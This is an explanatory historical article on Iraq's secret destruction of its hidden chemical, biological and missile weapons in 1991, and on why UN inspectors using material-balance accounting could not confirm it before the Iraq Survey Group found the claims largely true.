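# Iraq's 1991 weapons destruction claims and the Iraq Survey Group's finding that they were largely true

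## What Iraq had to prove after the 1991 Gulf War

The Iraq Survey Group (ISG), a US-led body with British and Australian members, searched Iraq after the 2003 invasion. In the key findings of its 2004 report, the ISG judged that Iraq had secretly destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991 and appeared to have destroyed its undeclared biological weapons in 1991 and 1992. The ISG also found no evidence that Iraq had kept any Scud-type missiles after 1991.

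Iraq began telling United Nations inspectors in 1992 about much of the weapons destruction it had carried out in 1991. The inspectors could not confirm it, and the belief that Iraq still held banned weapons became a central part of the American case for invading. Iraq's claim was largely true, but it failed to convince in large part because of what Iraq had agreed to prove, and to whom.

### The arsenal in early 1991

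Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and an American-led coalition drove its army out in January and February 1991. By then Iraq had been working on banned weapons for about two decades. UNMOVIC's *Unresolved Disarmament Issues* (2003), a working document by the second of the two UN inspection commissions, dates the start of the chemical programme to 1968 or 1969, the first contract for Scud missiles to 1972 and the first identifiable biological programme to about 1974. The war with Iran from 1980 to 1988 led Iraq to mass-produce these weapons. It had bombs filled with mustard agent by 1983, and in 1987 it successfully tested the Al-Husayn, a Scud modified to fly 650 kilometres, far enough to reach Tehran.

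The fullest count of what Iraq held in January 1991 is in a report by the first UN commission, circulated with *Letter dated 27 January 1999* (Türk and van Walsum, 1999). Iraq declared 127,941 "special munitions", meaning bombs, shells, rockets and warheads made for chemical or biological agent. About 28,600 of them were filled. Of the 819 Scuds that Iraq had bought from the Soviet Union, some 226 remained when the Gulf War began, and Iraq fired 93 of those during the war. Iraq also declared 157 aerial bombs and 25 missile warheads filled with biological agent. The bombs were R-400s, which Iraq had designed for chemical agent, and the warheads were "special warheads", the term for Al-Husayn warheads built to carry a chemical or biological fill. Iraq was also running a nuclear weapons programme but had not produced a bomb.

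These are Iraq's own figures, most of them given years later, and inspectors could not check all of them. The war had already damaged the evidence. Coalition bombing wrecked the main chemical plants and many thousands of chemical bombs and rockets, but most of the biological facilities survived. Iraq attributed the loss of 41,998 special munitions to the bombing. Inspectors accepted about 34,000 of these losses on the basis of physical remains, documents and other sources, but the storage sites were too badly damaged for anyone to count the pieces. Some of the gaps in Iraq's accounts would therefore have existed even if Iraq had been honest from the start.

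### The terms of Resolution 687

The UN Security Council set the ceasefire terms in *Resolution 687 (1991)*, passed on 3 April 1991 by twelve votes to one, with Cuba against and Ecuador and Yemen abstaining. Iraq had fifteen days to submit a declaration of the locations, amounts and types of everything the resolution banned. The ban covered all chemical and biological weapons and stocks of agent, all ballistic missiles with a range above 150 kilometres, and the laboratories and factories used to develop and make them. Parallel terms covered nuclear weapons and the material for making them.

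Iraq then had to accept the "destruction, removal, or rendering harmless, under international supervision" of all its chemical, biological and missile holdings. It was to hand the chemical and biological items over to inspectors for disposal, and to destroy the missiles itself while inspectors watched. It also had to promise never to acquire any of these items again and to accept long-term monitoring of its compliance.

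The Council used trade as leverage. It had banned nearly all commerce with Iraq in August 1990. Under paragraph 22 of Resolution 687, the ban on buying Iraqi goods, above all oil, would lapse once the Council had approved a compensation fund for victims of the invasion and agreed that Iraq had completed every disarmament step. It mattered later that disarming was not enough without the Council's agreement, which any permanent member could block, and that the paragraph offered no relief for partial compliance. Iraq would have remained under the embargo even if it had destroyed nine tenths of its arsenal under supervision but could not prove what had happened to the rest.

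By August 1998 the UN Security Council had reviewed the sanctions forty times and kept them in place each time, according to *Iraq*, a report for the US Congress (Katzman, 2004). From December 1996 Iraq could sell limited amounts of oil, mainly to pay for food and other humanitarian supplies. The embargo ended in May 2003, after Saddam Hussein's government had fallen.

Iraq accepted the resolution on 6 April 1991. UNSCOM's *Chronology of Main Events* records that the first declaration, on 18 April, listed some chemical weapons and 53 missiles and denied any biological weapons programme. The declaration left out much of the arsenal. That summer, without telling the inspectors, Iraq destroyed most of what it had hidden, in what is known as the unilateral destruction.

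### Four bodies that looked for the weapons

Resolution 687 created the UN Special Commission, or UNSCOM, to deal with Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and missiles. The Swedish diplomat Rolf Ekéus chaired it until 1997, when the Australian Richard Butler succeeded him. According to UNSCOM's *United Nations Special Commission*, an exchange of letters in May 1991 gave its inspectors, on paper, the right to enter any site in Iraq, move about without notice, copy any record, interview people, take samples and photograph from the air. UNSCOM carried out more than 250 inspection missions by December 1998. Its inspectors left that month, just before four days of American and British air strikes, and never returned.

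The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) did the corresponding work on Iraq's nuclear programme and had more success in building a complete picture. According to the Arms Control Association, an American research and advocacy group, the IAEA reported in February 1999 that it saw no sign of meaningful amounts of weapon-usable material left in Iraq, but added that it could not be absolutely certain because such material can be hidden.

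In December 1999 the Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), under Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA. UNMOVIC's staff were UN employees, whereas UNSCOM had borrowed most of its staff from governments, which fed suspicions that it served American interests. Iraq kept UNMOVIC out for nearly three years. Resolution 1441 of November 2002 then gave the inspectors further powers, including the right to interview Iraqis in private, outside the country if necessary. Inspections lasted less than four months, from 27 November 2002 until the eve of the invasion in March 2003. According to Blix's *Briefing of the Security Council, 14 February 2003*, only about 100 UNMOVIC inspectors and 15 from the IAEA were then in Iraq, a country larger than Germany.

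The ISG took over an American military search in May 2003 with about 1,500 people. It needed no inspection rights, since coalition forces occupied the country and had many of its former leaders in custody. David Kay, a former UN nuclear inspector, led the search for weapons until January 2004. His successor, Charles Duelfer, had spent years with the UN inspectors as UNSCOM's deputy chairman. The Iraq Survey Group (2004) report, usually called the Duelfer report, is dated 30 September 2004, and Duelfer added further papers in March 2005.

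### The material balance

UNSCOM built its work around a piece of bookkeeping called the material balance. It compared everything Iraq had made or bought with everything Iraq had used, destroyed or still held:

Unaccounted for = acquired − used − destroyed with proof − still held

Suppose a state made 1,000 chemical shells, fired 700 in a war and destroyed 200 in front of inspectors. It says it blew up the last 100 on its own, and when inspectors dig at the site they find fragments of 60. No shells remain in its declared stores.

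1,000 − 700 − 200 − 60 − 0 = 40

The 40 missing shells may be in a bunker. They may have been blown up with the other 60, leaving fragments too small or too scattered to count. An artillery officer may have recorded 700 shells fired when his guns fired 740. Or the factory may have reported 1,000 shells to meet a quota but delivered only 960, in which case the missing 40 never existed. Any of these explanations, or a mixture of them, would leave the same gap of 40, so an inspector cannot tell from the number alone what happened.

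Even a material balance with no gap doesn't prove that a state has accounted for all its weapons. If a state made 1,100 shells, declared 1,000 and hid the other 100, inspectors could find fragments of every declared shell and calculate a gap of zero. UNSCOM warned in its 1999 report that the balances often relied on totals that Iraq had declared and nobody had independently verified.

UNSCOM could independently check Iraq's totals for imported missiles because the supplier gave it delivery figures and engine serial numbers. Independent sources also backed up Iraq's records for many of the firings, and inspectors identified 83 engines among the remains of the 85 missiles that Iraq said it had destroyed on its own. In November 1997, UNSCOM's members said they were satisfied with the accounting for 817 of the 819 imported missiles. By contrast, UNSCOM declined to draw up a balance for the biological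 programme because it had no firm figures for what Iraq had made or destroyed.

"Unaccounted for" therefore describes the state of the evidence, and does not mean that inspectors knew of a weapon and could not find it. In February 2003, Blix briefed the Council on an Iraqi document that suggested some 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent were missing from the accounts. "One must not jump to the conclusion that they exist," he said, but he added that the possibility was not excluded. In June 2003, after the invasion, he again warned against inferring that an item existed from a gap in the accounts, as UN News reported in *Still no conclusions about existence of Iraq’s weapons, Blix tells Security Council* (2003). He also said that without evidence from the Iraqi side, nobody could be confident that the old programmes were over. UNMOVIC used "unresolved" in much the same way. Most of the issues on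 its list were there because convincing evidence was lacking, and only a few because the evidence contradicted Iraq's account.

### Two ways to be wrong

A verifier who finds a gap of 40 shells must eventually decide whether the state has complied. The verifier can wrongly clear a state that has hidden the shells, or wrongly accuse one that has kept the substance of the agreement, whether or not it can prove it. If any gap below 50 is allowed, a state with 40 shells in a bunker will pass, but if no gap is allowed, a state whose officer miscounted will fail. Making the rule stricter or looser only exchanges one error for the other. Better evidence can reduce both, but a state that destroys weapons in secret and keeps poor records deprives the verifier of that evidence.

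UNSCOM made the first of these errors in its first four years, when it reported favourable conclusions to the Council that generally rested on taking Iraq's declarations at face value. It had to revise them after August 1995, when the defection of Hussein Kamal, the head of Iraq's military industries, led Iraq to release a large cache of hidden documents. From then on UNSCOM insisted on physical remains or paperwork. That was a reasonable response to having been deceived, but it also made UNSCOM more likely to reject a true statement that came without either.

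In August 1998 Iraq argued that UNSCOM must either show that Iraq still had banned weapons or declare it disarmed. UNSCOM refused, and the text of Resolution 687 supported its position by requiring Iraq to make disclosures and the commission to verify them. The UNSCOM report that Türk and van Walsum circulated also gives a practical reason. Iraq controlled the most important information, so the risk of serious error would be high if inspectors had to prove its guilt. UNMOVIC later acknowledged in *Observations and Lessons Learned* that proving a country has nothing left is very difficult, and in many cases impossible. The two positions are compatible. It made sense to put the burden of proof on Iraq because it held the records, but this arrangement assumed that Iraq still had them.

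Whether Iraq destroyed its weapons is a separate question from whether it followed the rules in doing so, and from whether anyone outside the Iraqi government could have confirmed the destruction at the time. The ISG concluded that Iraq had largely destroyed them, with more confidence about chemical weapons than about bulk agent, the biological warfare material that Iraq kept in tanks and drums. Iraq would have broken the rules even if it had destroyed every shell, because Resolution 687 required a full declaration first and supervision during the destruction. UNMOVIC later concluded that Iraq had destroyed so much of the supporting documentation along with the weapons that a full accounting was no longer possible.

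## Summer 1991: the secret destruction of the hidden weapons

In April 1991 Iraq chose to declare some of its banned weapons and hide the rest. Within three months it had begun destroying what it had hidden. Most of the evidence about these decisions comes from Iraqi officials and scientists whom the ISG questioned after the 2003 invasion, many of them in custody and worried about prosecution. *Regime Strategic Intent*, the Duelfer report's chapter on Saddam Hussein's aims, warns that detainees tended to blame people who could not contradict them, such as the dead. That warning applies to much of what they said about Hussein Kamal, the central figure in these events, whose relatives killed him after he returned to Iraq in February 1996.

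### The April decision

Kamal, Saddam's son-in-law, ran Iraq's military industries. In the week after the Security Council passed Resolution 687, his senior deputy, Amir al-Sa'adi, called together the heads of the missile, chemical, biological and nuclear programmes. According to *Biological Warfare*, the Duelfer report's biological chapter, they brought inventories of their weapons, launchers, bulk agent, raw materials and machinery, with recommendations on what to declare. Iraq's managers therefore had the basis for a full declaration.

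Sa'adi and the programme heads set out the choices in a paper. Iraq could declare everything and cooperate. It could declare all its sites and weapons but keep quiet about work still under development, such as the nuclear programme, unless inspectors asked. Or it could hide everything and rely on the coalition's claim that bombing had already destroyed it. The paper may also have offered a fourth option, to submit a few lines and wait for the UN to say what more it wanted. One or two of the options called for Iraq to destroy the biological programme on its own, and another called for it to admit only to biological research and development.

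The paper went to Kamal, who combined elements of several options. Sa'adi and the programme heads then worked out which items to declare. Iraq would admit to some of its chemical weapons and missiles but not mention its biological and nuclear weapons programmes. It submitted its first declaration on that basis in April and a more detailed one in May. The ISG could not establish whether Saddam took part in the decision, but judged that he probably did.

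The officials gave the ISG different reasons for the concealment. One man who had attended the April meeting said Kamal thought a full declaration would embarrass Iraq and bring scrutiny. Tariq Aziz, the former deputy prime minister, said Kamal wanted to keep the weapons for future use, and guessed that he had the United States, Israel or Kuwait in mind. Amir Rashid, another of Kamal's deputies, guessed that the concealment was meant to deter the American forces still in Kuwait and southern Iraq. A fourth official thought Saddam had made the decision himself, out of fear of Iran, Israel and perhaps other neighbours. A fifth said Iraq kept its missiles in case the Shia uprising of 1991, in which he believed Iran was involved, led to another war.

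Several of these answers are guesses about another man's motives. Officials agreed more on why hiding the weapons had seemed safe. Most had expected the UN to apply the resolution without much vigour and the inspectors to stay for a couple of months. Saddam expected sanctions to last three years at most. On those assumptions, Iraq could declare only some of its weapons, give those up, wait for the inspectors to leave and keep the rest.

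Iraq had dispersed its chemical and biological weapons before the war and left the undeclared ones where they were. It kept the biological R-400 bombs at an airfield in western Iraq and at al-Aziziyah, a bombing range southeast of Baghdad. Fifteen biological warheads lay in a canal embankment northwest of the capital and ten more in a disused railway tunnel to the northeast. The army's missile command hid missiles, launchers and warheads, while the Special Republican Guard, an elite force that answered directly to Saddam, hid equipment for enriching uranium. In 1991 UNSCOM's inspectors often gave 24 hours' notice of the sites they meant to visit, which allowed Iraq to move things out first.

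### The June inspection and the order to destroy

In late June 1991 an IAEA team led by David Kay, who later ran the ISG's search, tried to enter sites at Abu Ghraib and Fallujah. The Iraqis kept the team out and fired warning shots over the inspectors' heads. The inspectors still obtained photographs and videotape indicating that Iraq was hiding undeclared enrichment equipment, and an international uproar followed.

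According to several senior officials, the episode caused alarm and some panic among Iraq's leaders, especially Kamal. Saddam appointed a committee under Aziz to deal with inspections. Mahmud Bilal, a scientist who had led the loading of chemical and biological agents into weapons, told the ISG that the leadership feared a new war with the United States. Some officials had seen the weapons as a deterrent, but they could now provoke an attack.

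Bilal, who worked at al-Muthanna, Iraq's main chemical weapons complex, said that Rashid telephoned him at the end of June with an order to destroy all the hidden chemical and biological munitions within 48 hours. When Bilal replied that this was impossible, Rashid told him to draw on the air force and the surface-to-surface missile force, so Bilal gathered his colleagues, went to the storage sites and began. The ISG concluded that Iraq destroyed most of the hidden chemical stockpile in July and finished by the end of the year.

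The Duelfer report (*Comprehensive Report of the Special Advisor to the DCI on Iraq’s WMD*, 2004) gives more than one version of who ordered the destruction. In one passage of its chemical chapter, Saddam gives Bilal the order, and in a later passage Rashid does. In *Regime Strategic Intent*, Saddam instructs Kamal in July. These versions are easy to reconcile if Rashid was passing on a decision made above him.

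The accounts of the biological programme are harder to reconcile. Husam Amin, who later headed the Iraqi office that dealt with inspectors, said Kamal decided in April both to destroy the biological weapons and not to declare them. Rihab Taha, the scientist in charge of the bacterial work, said Kamal gave a spoken order in early May to destroy all the agent and paperwork. Bilal dated the order to destroy the munitions to the end of June. The ISG could not tell whether the original plan included destroying the weapons or only cleaning laboratories and factories. The June crisis explains the rush to blow up munitions, but Iraq had probably started removing traces of its biological programme some weeks earlier to hide it.

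Much of this history comes from Bilal's account. Other witnesses confirmed parts of it, and UN inspectors had verified some of the destruction. Still, the ISG called its heavy dependence on him "a weakness in our analysis".

### How Iraq disposed of the weapons

The crews neutralised the agent in the biological munitions with chemicals, then blew up the casings. They destroyed the bombs at two places on the al-Aziziyah range. They neutralised the warheads where they were stored, then took them for demolition to al-Nibai, a desert site northwest of Baghdad where Iraq also destroyed 20 hidden chemical warheads. Iraq blew up undeclared chemical R-400 bombs at the airbases where it had dispersed them. Crews also blew up missiles and buried the wreckage in the desert, and they melted down some other items.

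Iraq disposed of the chemicals more crudely. It dumped 1.5 tons of spoiled VX, a nerve agent, at al-Muthanna. According to Bilal, workers mixed 157 tons of one VX ingredient into the soil near Fallujah and destroyed 55 tons of another near Samarra. Al-Muthanna gave other chemicals to civilian factories as solvents. Another 10 tons of an ingredient for mustard agent, stored in the city of Samarra, was forgotten until a month after the other chemicals were gone. Workers then burned it, and Iraq never declared it to the UN.

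The accounts of the bulk biological agent are the most confused. Iraq told the UN that it had stored all of it at al-Hakam, its main biological production plant, and destroyed it there in July and August 1991. Staff did neutralise anthrax at al-Hakam, hold it for a time in a septic tank and dump it on the ground nearby. But Taha told the ISG that in April they had moved some of the plant's agent to a bungalow at Radwaniyah, on the edge of Baghdad, and later disposed of it there. Iraq never declared this. Those involved said they had been too frightened to tell the regime that they had dumped anthrax, even neutralised anthrax, within sight of one of Saddam's main palaces, and that correcting the account would only have caused trouble with the UN. Another official from the programme said that a truck carrying several tanks of agent drove around Baghdad for part of 1991, until September or October,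 although Iraq had said the tanks were destroyed in July.

These false statements concealed acts of destruction. By their own account, the people responsible were hiding where they had poured the anthrax away, but an inspector who caught Iraq in one of these statements would reasonably have suspected that it still had anthrax.

### What Iraq kept

Iraq kept much of what it would need to rebuild its programmes. After the first declaration, Kamal ordered every weapons establishment to collect its technical documents and hand them to the security services. On two or three occasions in April and May 1991, guards drove truckloads of documents to a meeting point in Baghdad and turned them over. Iraq kept some of the nuclear papers for a time in a railway wagon that shuttled between Baghdad and Hadithah, in the west of the country. According to his secretary, Saddam also told the scientists in 1991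 to "preserve plans in their minds".

Iraq also kept chemical-programme equipment with both civilian and military uses. According to the missile chapter of the *Comprehensive Report of the Special Advisor to the DCI on Iraq's WMD* (2004), it also kept two Scud-type missiles until late 1991 so that its engineers could learn how to build more.

The largest thing Iraq kept was the al-Hakam plant, which the coalition had not known about and never bombed. In April 1991 Taha personally briefed Saddam on a plan to convert it to making a biological pesticide, and the managers added a second civilian product, a protein grown from microbes. Bilal told the ISG that the whole effort was a "100% cover story". The protein was a poor cover, because Iraq calculated that it needed 70 tonnes a year and al-Hakam could produce only kilograms. The plant still kept operating, with its fermentation equipment and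 trained staff, until inspectors had it demolished in 1996.

The ISG judged that Iraq preserved its biological capability so that it could restart the programme when inspections and sanctions ended. Destroying the stockpile was a real step towards disarmament, but the government had not given up the idea of having biological weapons again.

### How the method ruined the proof

Iraq destroyed the weapons so that inspectors would find nothing, which left it with little evidence when it later wanted to convince them that the weapons were gone. The orders for the biological programme were the most thorough. Workers scrubbed the equipment, surfaces, drains and sewers at al-Hakam with disinfectant. They blew up what the bombing had left of the laboratory at al-Salman, south of Baghdad, then levelled and landscaped the ground. Taha said that she collected the programme's documents, kept a few, and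 destroyed or buried the rest. She also had the scientists sign a paper that forbade them, on pain of death, to tell inspectors about the production of any biological agent. According to the head of the centre that ran the programme, the clean-up was finished before the first UN biological inspection in August 1991.

No outsider watched any of the destruction. Iraq told the Security Council in November 1997 that it had made no written or visual record because "it was not foreseen that Iraq needed to prove the destruction to anybody". That was an overstatement, since Iraq produced supporting documents for 527 of the chemical R-400s and for the 45 special warheads it had destroyed. But the surviving documents did not always match participants' memories. At al-Aziziyah, one participant reported that his team had destroyed three tanks of anthrax, while the range commander's log listed two. Bilal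 came to believe that Iraq's official figure of 157 biological bombs destroyed at the range was wrong because it came from an officer's diary. He put the number at 133 or 134.

Bilal said that nobody had kept records when Iraq filled its biological warheads, so no one knew for certain how many held anthrax and how many held other agents. Fragments could show that a warhead had been blown up, but not whether Iraq's account of the contents was complete, because there was no filling record to compare them with.

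Iraq did have good records of its missiles, which makes its declaration of their destruction harder to understand. *Resolving the Retained Scud-Variant Missile Question*, an annex to the Duelfer report, found that Iraq had apparently compiled the declaration from the recollections of more than 100 soldiers and other witnesses, and had not matched the wreckage to serial numbers. The ISG thought this method so prone to error that Iraq should probably not have sent the results to the UN as its official position. The ISG also recovered an Iraqi document that listed all 819 imported Scuds by serial number and accounted for nearly all of them. Iraq had reportedly never given it to the inspectors.

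The scattered wreckage was poor evidence. In 1992 searchers noted two missile parts among the debris, one of them a nozzle with an illegible serial number. When they rechecked the debris in 1996, they could find neither part. The engines concerned stayed on the list of items that Iraq could not fully explain.

Sa'adi later compared the harm that the secret destruction did to Iraq with the harm done by the invasion of Kuwait. Iraq could have handed the same weapons to UNSCOM in July 1991, and the inspectors' own records would then have proved that they were gone. But Iraq would have had to admit that the declaration it made three months earlier, in April, was false.

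### The March 1992 admission

Iraq breached Resolution 687 by destroying the weapons without inspectors. It had already breached the resolution once by submitting a false declaration.

When the Security Council passed Resolution 707 on 15 August 1991, it did not know that Iraq had already destroyed much of its hidden arsenal. The resolution condemned Iraq's "flagrant violation" of its obligations, demanded a "full, final, and complete disclosure" of its weapons programmes, and ordered it to stop concealing material and equipment. Iraq could have met the demand for disclosure by explaining what it had just done, but it waited seven more months and then gave only a partial account.

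In March 1992 Iraq told UNSCOM that it had held back 85 missiles, more than 130 missile warheads and eight working launchers, along with chemical munitions and agents. It said it had decided in late June 1991 to destroy these items, had done so in secret, and had not fully documented the destruction.

Inspectors had spent the previous year overseeing the destruction of declared weapons, and the admission showed them how misleading Iraq's original declaration had been. Iraq had 133 operational missiles left after the war. It gave up 48 for destruction under UNSCOM's supervision and hid the other 85, or 64 per cent. It declared 30 of its 75 special warheads and hid 45, or 60 per cent. UNSCOM later estimated that Iraq had also hidden more than half of its chemical weapons.

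Iraq had also hidden all of its biological weapons, and in March 1992 it still did not admit that they had existed. Iraq had filled 25 of the 45 hidden special warheads with biological agent, but it did not identify them as biological until after Kamal fled to Jordan in August 1995. When Saddam's secretary asked Kamal in late 1991 whether Iraq would declare the biological programme, Kamal answered that it would not be necessary and that he would order the scientists to hide the evidence in their homes.

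Iraq was therefore asking UNSCOM to take its word about one part of the secret destruction while lying about another. It did not admit until 1 July 1995 that it had produced biological agent in bulk, and it still denied having put any into weapons.

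## 1992 to 1998: why inspectors could not confirm the destruction

UNSCOM did not investigate the secret destruction very closely when Iraq first admitted it. In 1992 its inspectors examined the wreckage and found it broadly consistent with what Iraq had declared by then. UNSCOM investigated more thoroughly after August 1995, when it learned how much Iraq had concealed, and continued until Iraq stopped cooperating in August 1998. Its final report, in January 1999, described this as forensic work it was never meant to do. UNSCOM was supposed to supervise the destruction of Iraq's weapons, but its inspectors were instead digging in the desert for the remains of weapons Iraq had destroyed five to seven years earlier.

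### What each kind of evidence could show

The most direct test was to dig up the remains of the missile warheads and count them. An explosion breaks a warhead into many pieces, so the inspectors counted one distinctive part. UNSCOM's *Letter dated 19 February 1998 from the Executive Chairman* (1998), which reports on two meetings between Iraqi and international experts, explains that the inspectors counted nose cones for imported and special warheads and a structural ring for warheads Iraq had built itself. A nose cone in a pit is good evidence that Iraq destroyed one warhead, but it does not show what the warhead contained, when Iraq destroyed it or how many others Iraq had made.

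Inspectors had serious difficulty establishing how many warheads Iraq had made itself, because Iraq offered no production records. Iraq had calculated its total by adding the warheads it said it had used to those it said it had destroyed, so the figures would balance even if it had hidden some. The inspectors tried to set an upper limit by tracing a type of ring used in the warheads, which Iraq said it had imported and could not make. Iraq declared 196 of these rings, and by February 1998 the inspectors had found 121 of them in the wreckage. The experts thought Iraq's account of the imported rings was credible, but they doubted that Iraq had been unable to make its own. If it could, counting the imported rings would not reliably limit the number of warheads.

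Inspectors could not count the munitions that Iraq had melted down. Iraq showed them metal ingots that it said had once been 15,000 rockets and 600 bombs, but UNSCOM did not accept the ingots as proof. Iraq said it had destroyed 29,662 chemical and biological munitions on its own, and UNSCOM accepted that claim for about 13,660 of them. Nearly all the rest were empty casings that Iraq said it had melted, and only about 100 were weapons that Iraq said it had filled with biological agent.

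Laboratories could find traces of agent on metal or in soil years later, but could not work out from them how much had been destroyed. Samples from the site where Iraq said it had dumped 1.5 tonnes of the nerve agent VX contained a breakdown product of VX, so Iraq had evidently dumped some there, but UNSCOM could not confirm the amount. The samples also contained a stabiliser for VX, although Iraq had said that it used only two grams of stabiliser, all for research. At al-Hakam, the main biological plant, samples from a disposal site contained live anthrax spores. This supported Iraq's claim that it had dumped anthrax there, but contradicted its claim that it had killed the spores first.

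Aerial photographs helped UNSCOM check the dates and places Iraq declared. For six years Iraq said it had destroyed some of its missile launchers at Bismayah in July 1991. UNSCOM marked the declared spots with crosses visible from the air, then found no sign of destruction at those spots in photographs from July 1991. In August 1997 Iraq changed the date to October 1991. UNSCOM described this to the Security Council in a June 1998 briefing (republished by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2008) and said Iraq had coached its witnesses to support the false date.

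The coaching reduced the value of all interviews. UNSCOM held hundreds, and witnesses who agreed might have remembered the same event or been told what to say. Interviews were more useful as a source of leads. Izzadine al-Majid, a major in the Special Republican Guard, told UNSCOM that in July 1991 he had hidden missile-making equipment at a villa west of Baghdad after others had diverted it from the destruction, and that the Guard had collected it in March 1992. Iraq had declared none of this.

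Inspectors could settle a question with Iraqi documents that were complete and dated from the time, but Iraq often supplied fragments. In July 1998 inspectors at air force headquarters found a document indicating that Iraq had used about 6,000 fewer chemical bombs in the 1980s than it had declared. Iraqi officials took the document from the chief inspector and refused to give it back. If Iraq had dropped fewer bombs in the war with Iran, it should have had more left in 1991, so the document cast doubt on the starting figure for the chemical material balance. It did not prove that 6,000 more bombs existed, because UNSCOM had been unable to verify how many Iraq had made or bought.

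The best evidence came from outside Iraq. Suppliers' records helped UNSCOM account for all but two of the imported missiles. But many foreign governments and companies did not answer its questions about chemicals, so it could not verify Iraq's purchases of several thousand tonnes of chemical ingredients. Even complete sales records could not have shown what Iraq did with the goods after they arrived.

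### The count of 45 special warheads

Iraq said it had destroyed 45 special warheads in July 1991. In April 1992 it took inspectors to the demolition site at al-Nibai and showed them what it said were the remains of 45 chemical warheads. The inspectors counted 43 nose cones and believed they had confirmed the claim. Iraq later admitted it had planted about 25 of the cones. Only 20 of the 45 warheads had been chemical, and the planted cones stood in for the biological warheads, which Iraq had not yet admitted having.

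UNSCOM therefore had to count again. Between August 1997 and June 1998 it surveyed and excavated every site where Iraq said warhead remains could be found. By February 1998 it had the remains of 39 or 40 special warheads, but eight of these came from a pit about a kilometre from the two pits Iraq had declared. Iraq first suggested that a farmer had dug up the scrap and reburied it. The experts thought the pieces looked more like they came from a separate demolition, which might mean that Iraq had made more special warheads than it admitted. Iraq then said it might have destroyed up to 13 chemical warheads at the extra pit. But every Iraqi participant UNSCOM had interviewed had said all the destruction took place in the original area.

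By the end of the excavation, UNSCOM had identified the remains of 43 to 45 special warheads, along with three built for training. It also found Iraq's account of how it had blown them up generally plausible. Iraq's number was accurate or very nearly so, and the true count was almost the same as the fraudulent one Iraq had given in 1992.

Inspectors found it harder to establish what the warheads had contained. Iraq said the 20 chemical warheads had held only an alcohol, one of the two ingredients that combine to make the nerve agent sarin. In 1998, laboratories reported traces of broken-down VX on some of the fragments, although Iraq denied ever putting VX into weapons.

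Iraq's account of the 25 biological warheads kept changing. In September 1995 it said that 15 had held botulinum toxin and ten had held anthrax. It later declared 16 with botulinum toxin, five with anthrax and four with aflatoxin, a poison that moulds produce. In 1998 UNSCOM tested the fragments and found anthrax on containers from at least seven warheads, two more than Iraq had declared. That July Iraq swapped two of its figures, declaring 16 warheads with anthrax and five with botulinum toxin. Amir Rashid, by then a minister, said the new figure for botulinum toxin came from mathematical reasoning together with the laboratory results, so Iraq was adjusting its account to fit what the inspectors had found. The Iraq Inquiry, Britain's public inquiry into the 2003 war, quotes UNSCOM's objection that the new version contradicted three years of statements by the men who had filled and destroyed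 the warheads.

The warheads' contents mattered because they affected the accounting for anthrax. By Iraq's figures each warhead held 145 litres of agent, so counting 11 of them as anthrax instead of botulinum toxin added 1,595 litres to the anthrax in warheads. Iraq insisted that its figure for total anthrax production was still correct, and suggested that fewer of its R-400 bombs had held anthrax than it had said. Each bomb held 85 litres, so the figures would balance if about 19 of the bombs counted as anthrax had held botulinum toxin instead. That is possible, but Iraq had no filling records to support it, and UNSCOM had found no anthrax on the bomb fragments at the destruction site.

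Even if the inspectors had known what every warhead had been filled with, they could not have ruled out that Iraq had emptied some before blowing them up. UNSCOM made this point about biological weapons in general. Finding all the casings was good evidence that Iraq no longer had the warheads, but much weaker evidence that it no longer had the agent.

Iraq and UNSCOM also disagreed about when the warheads were destroyed. An Iraqi document recorded that 15 special warheads reached al-Nibai at 10 p.m. on 8 July 1991, and Iraq said it destroyed them the next day. An aerial photograph from 9 July shows no warheads or destruction there, and the physical evidence indicated that Iraq had not destroyed all 15 at once. UNSCOM concluded that Iraq had kept some biological warheads past the declared date, and reasoned that it might also have kept missiles to carry them. The suspicion was fair, but by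 then UNSCOM had dug up the remains of nearly all the declared warheads, and late destruction would explain the evidence at least as well as a hidden reserve. Iraq added to the suspicion by repeatedly naming hiding places that UNSCOM could not confirm, most recently in December 1998.

### How false declarations devalued true ones

Resolution 707 demanded a "full, final, and complete disclosure", and Iraq submitted a long series of documents under that title. It submitted three for its chemical programme, along with about 20 sets of clarifications. UNSCOM counted five for the biological programme between May 1992 and September 1997. The Iraq Inquiry calls the June 1996 version the sixth and reports that UNSCOM judged it "not credible".

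The biological declarations were the least truthful. Before the first biological inspection in August 1991, Iraqi officials rehearsed answers to the questions they expected. They told the inspectors that Iraq had run a small research programme that ended in August 1990, and Iraq kept to that story for almost four years. At al-Hakam, it showed inspectors a fake laboratory and introduced a scientist, Nasser Hindawi, as director of the protein factory that served as the site's cover. Hindawi later admitted that he had not been working on the protein project at the time.

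UNSCOM used purchase records to discredit Iraq's story. In late 1994 it discovered that in 1988 Iraq had imported 39 tonnes of growth medium, the nutrient in which laboratories grow bacteria, which was far more than its civilian industry could use. Iraq said the medium was for medical diagnosis and produced supporting documents, which it later admitted it had "recreated". It had also asked regional health departments to sign false receipts. In July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had used the medium to make anthrax and botulinum toxin. In a new declaration on 4 August, it again denied that it had put either into weapons.

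Iraq also gave false figures for other weapons to hide its biological programme. It could not declare biological bombs while it denied having the programme, so it declared some of them as chemical. In 1992 it said it had destroyed 40 chemical R-400 bombs at the al-Aziziyah range. Later it said it had destroyed 157 biological bombs there and no chemical ones. Iraq understated its chemical programme too. Its first three declarations included no VX. It then declared 260 kilograms in March 1995 and 3.9 tonnes by 1996. UNSCOM attributed these increases to its own investigations.

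In 1998 Iraq denied having biological weapons, and it probably had none. But inspectors could not learn much from the denial, because Iraq had also denied having them in April 1991, when it was hiding bombs and warheads filled with biological agents. Iraq's admissions had become less useful too. UNSCOM noticed that Iraq tended to release a document or concede a point only after learning that the inspectors already knew about it. Each new admission therefore seemed to reflect how much UNSCOM had discovered, and gave no assurance that there was nothing more to find.

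UNSCOM acknowledged in its June 1998 briefing that some of Iraq's accounts had proved correct. It also gave Iraq several chances to argue its case before outside experts. In March 1998, at Iraq's request, 18 experts from 15 countries met Iraqi officials in Vienna to discuss the biological declaration. Iraq brought no new information, and the experts found the declaration deficient in every area. Another panel reached a similar conclusion in Baghdad that July. By then Iraq may not have had the records needed to satisfy the experts. UNSCOM did not believe this, because Iraq had said many times that documents no longer existed, and then inspectors had found them or Iraq had produced them.

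### Hussein Kamal's defection

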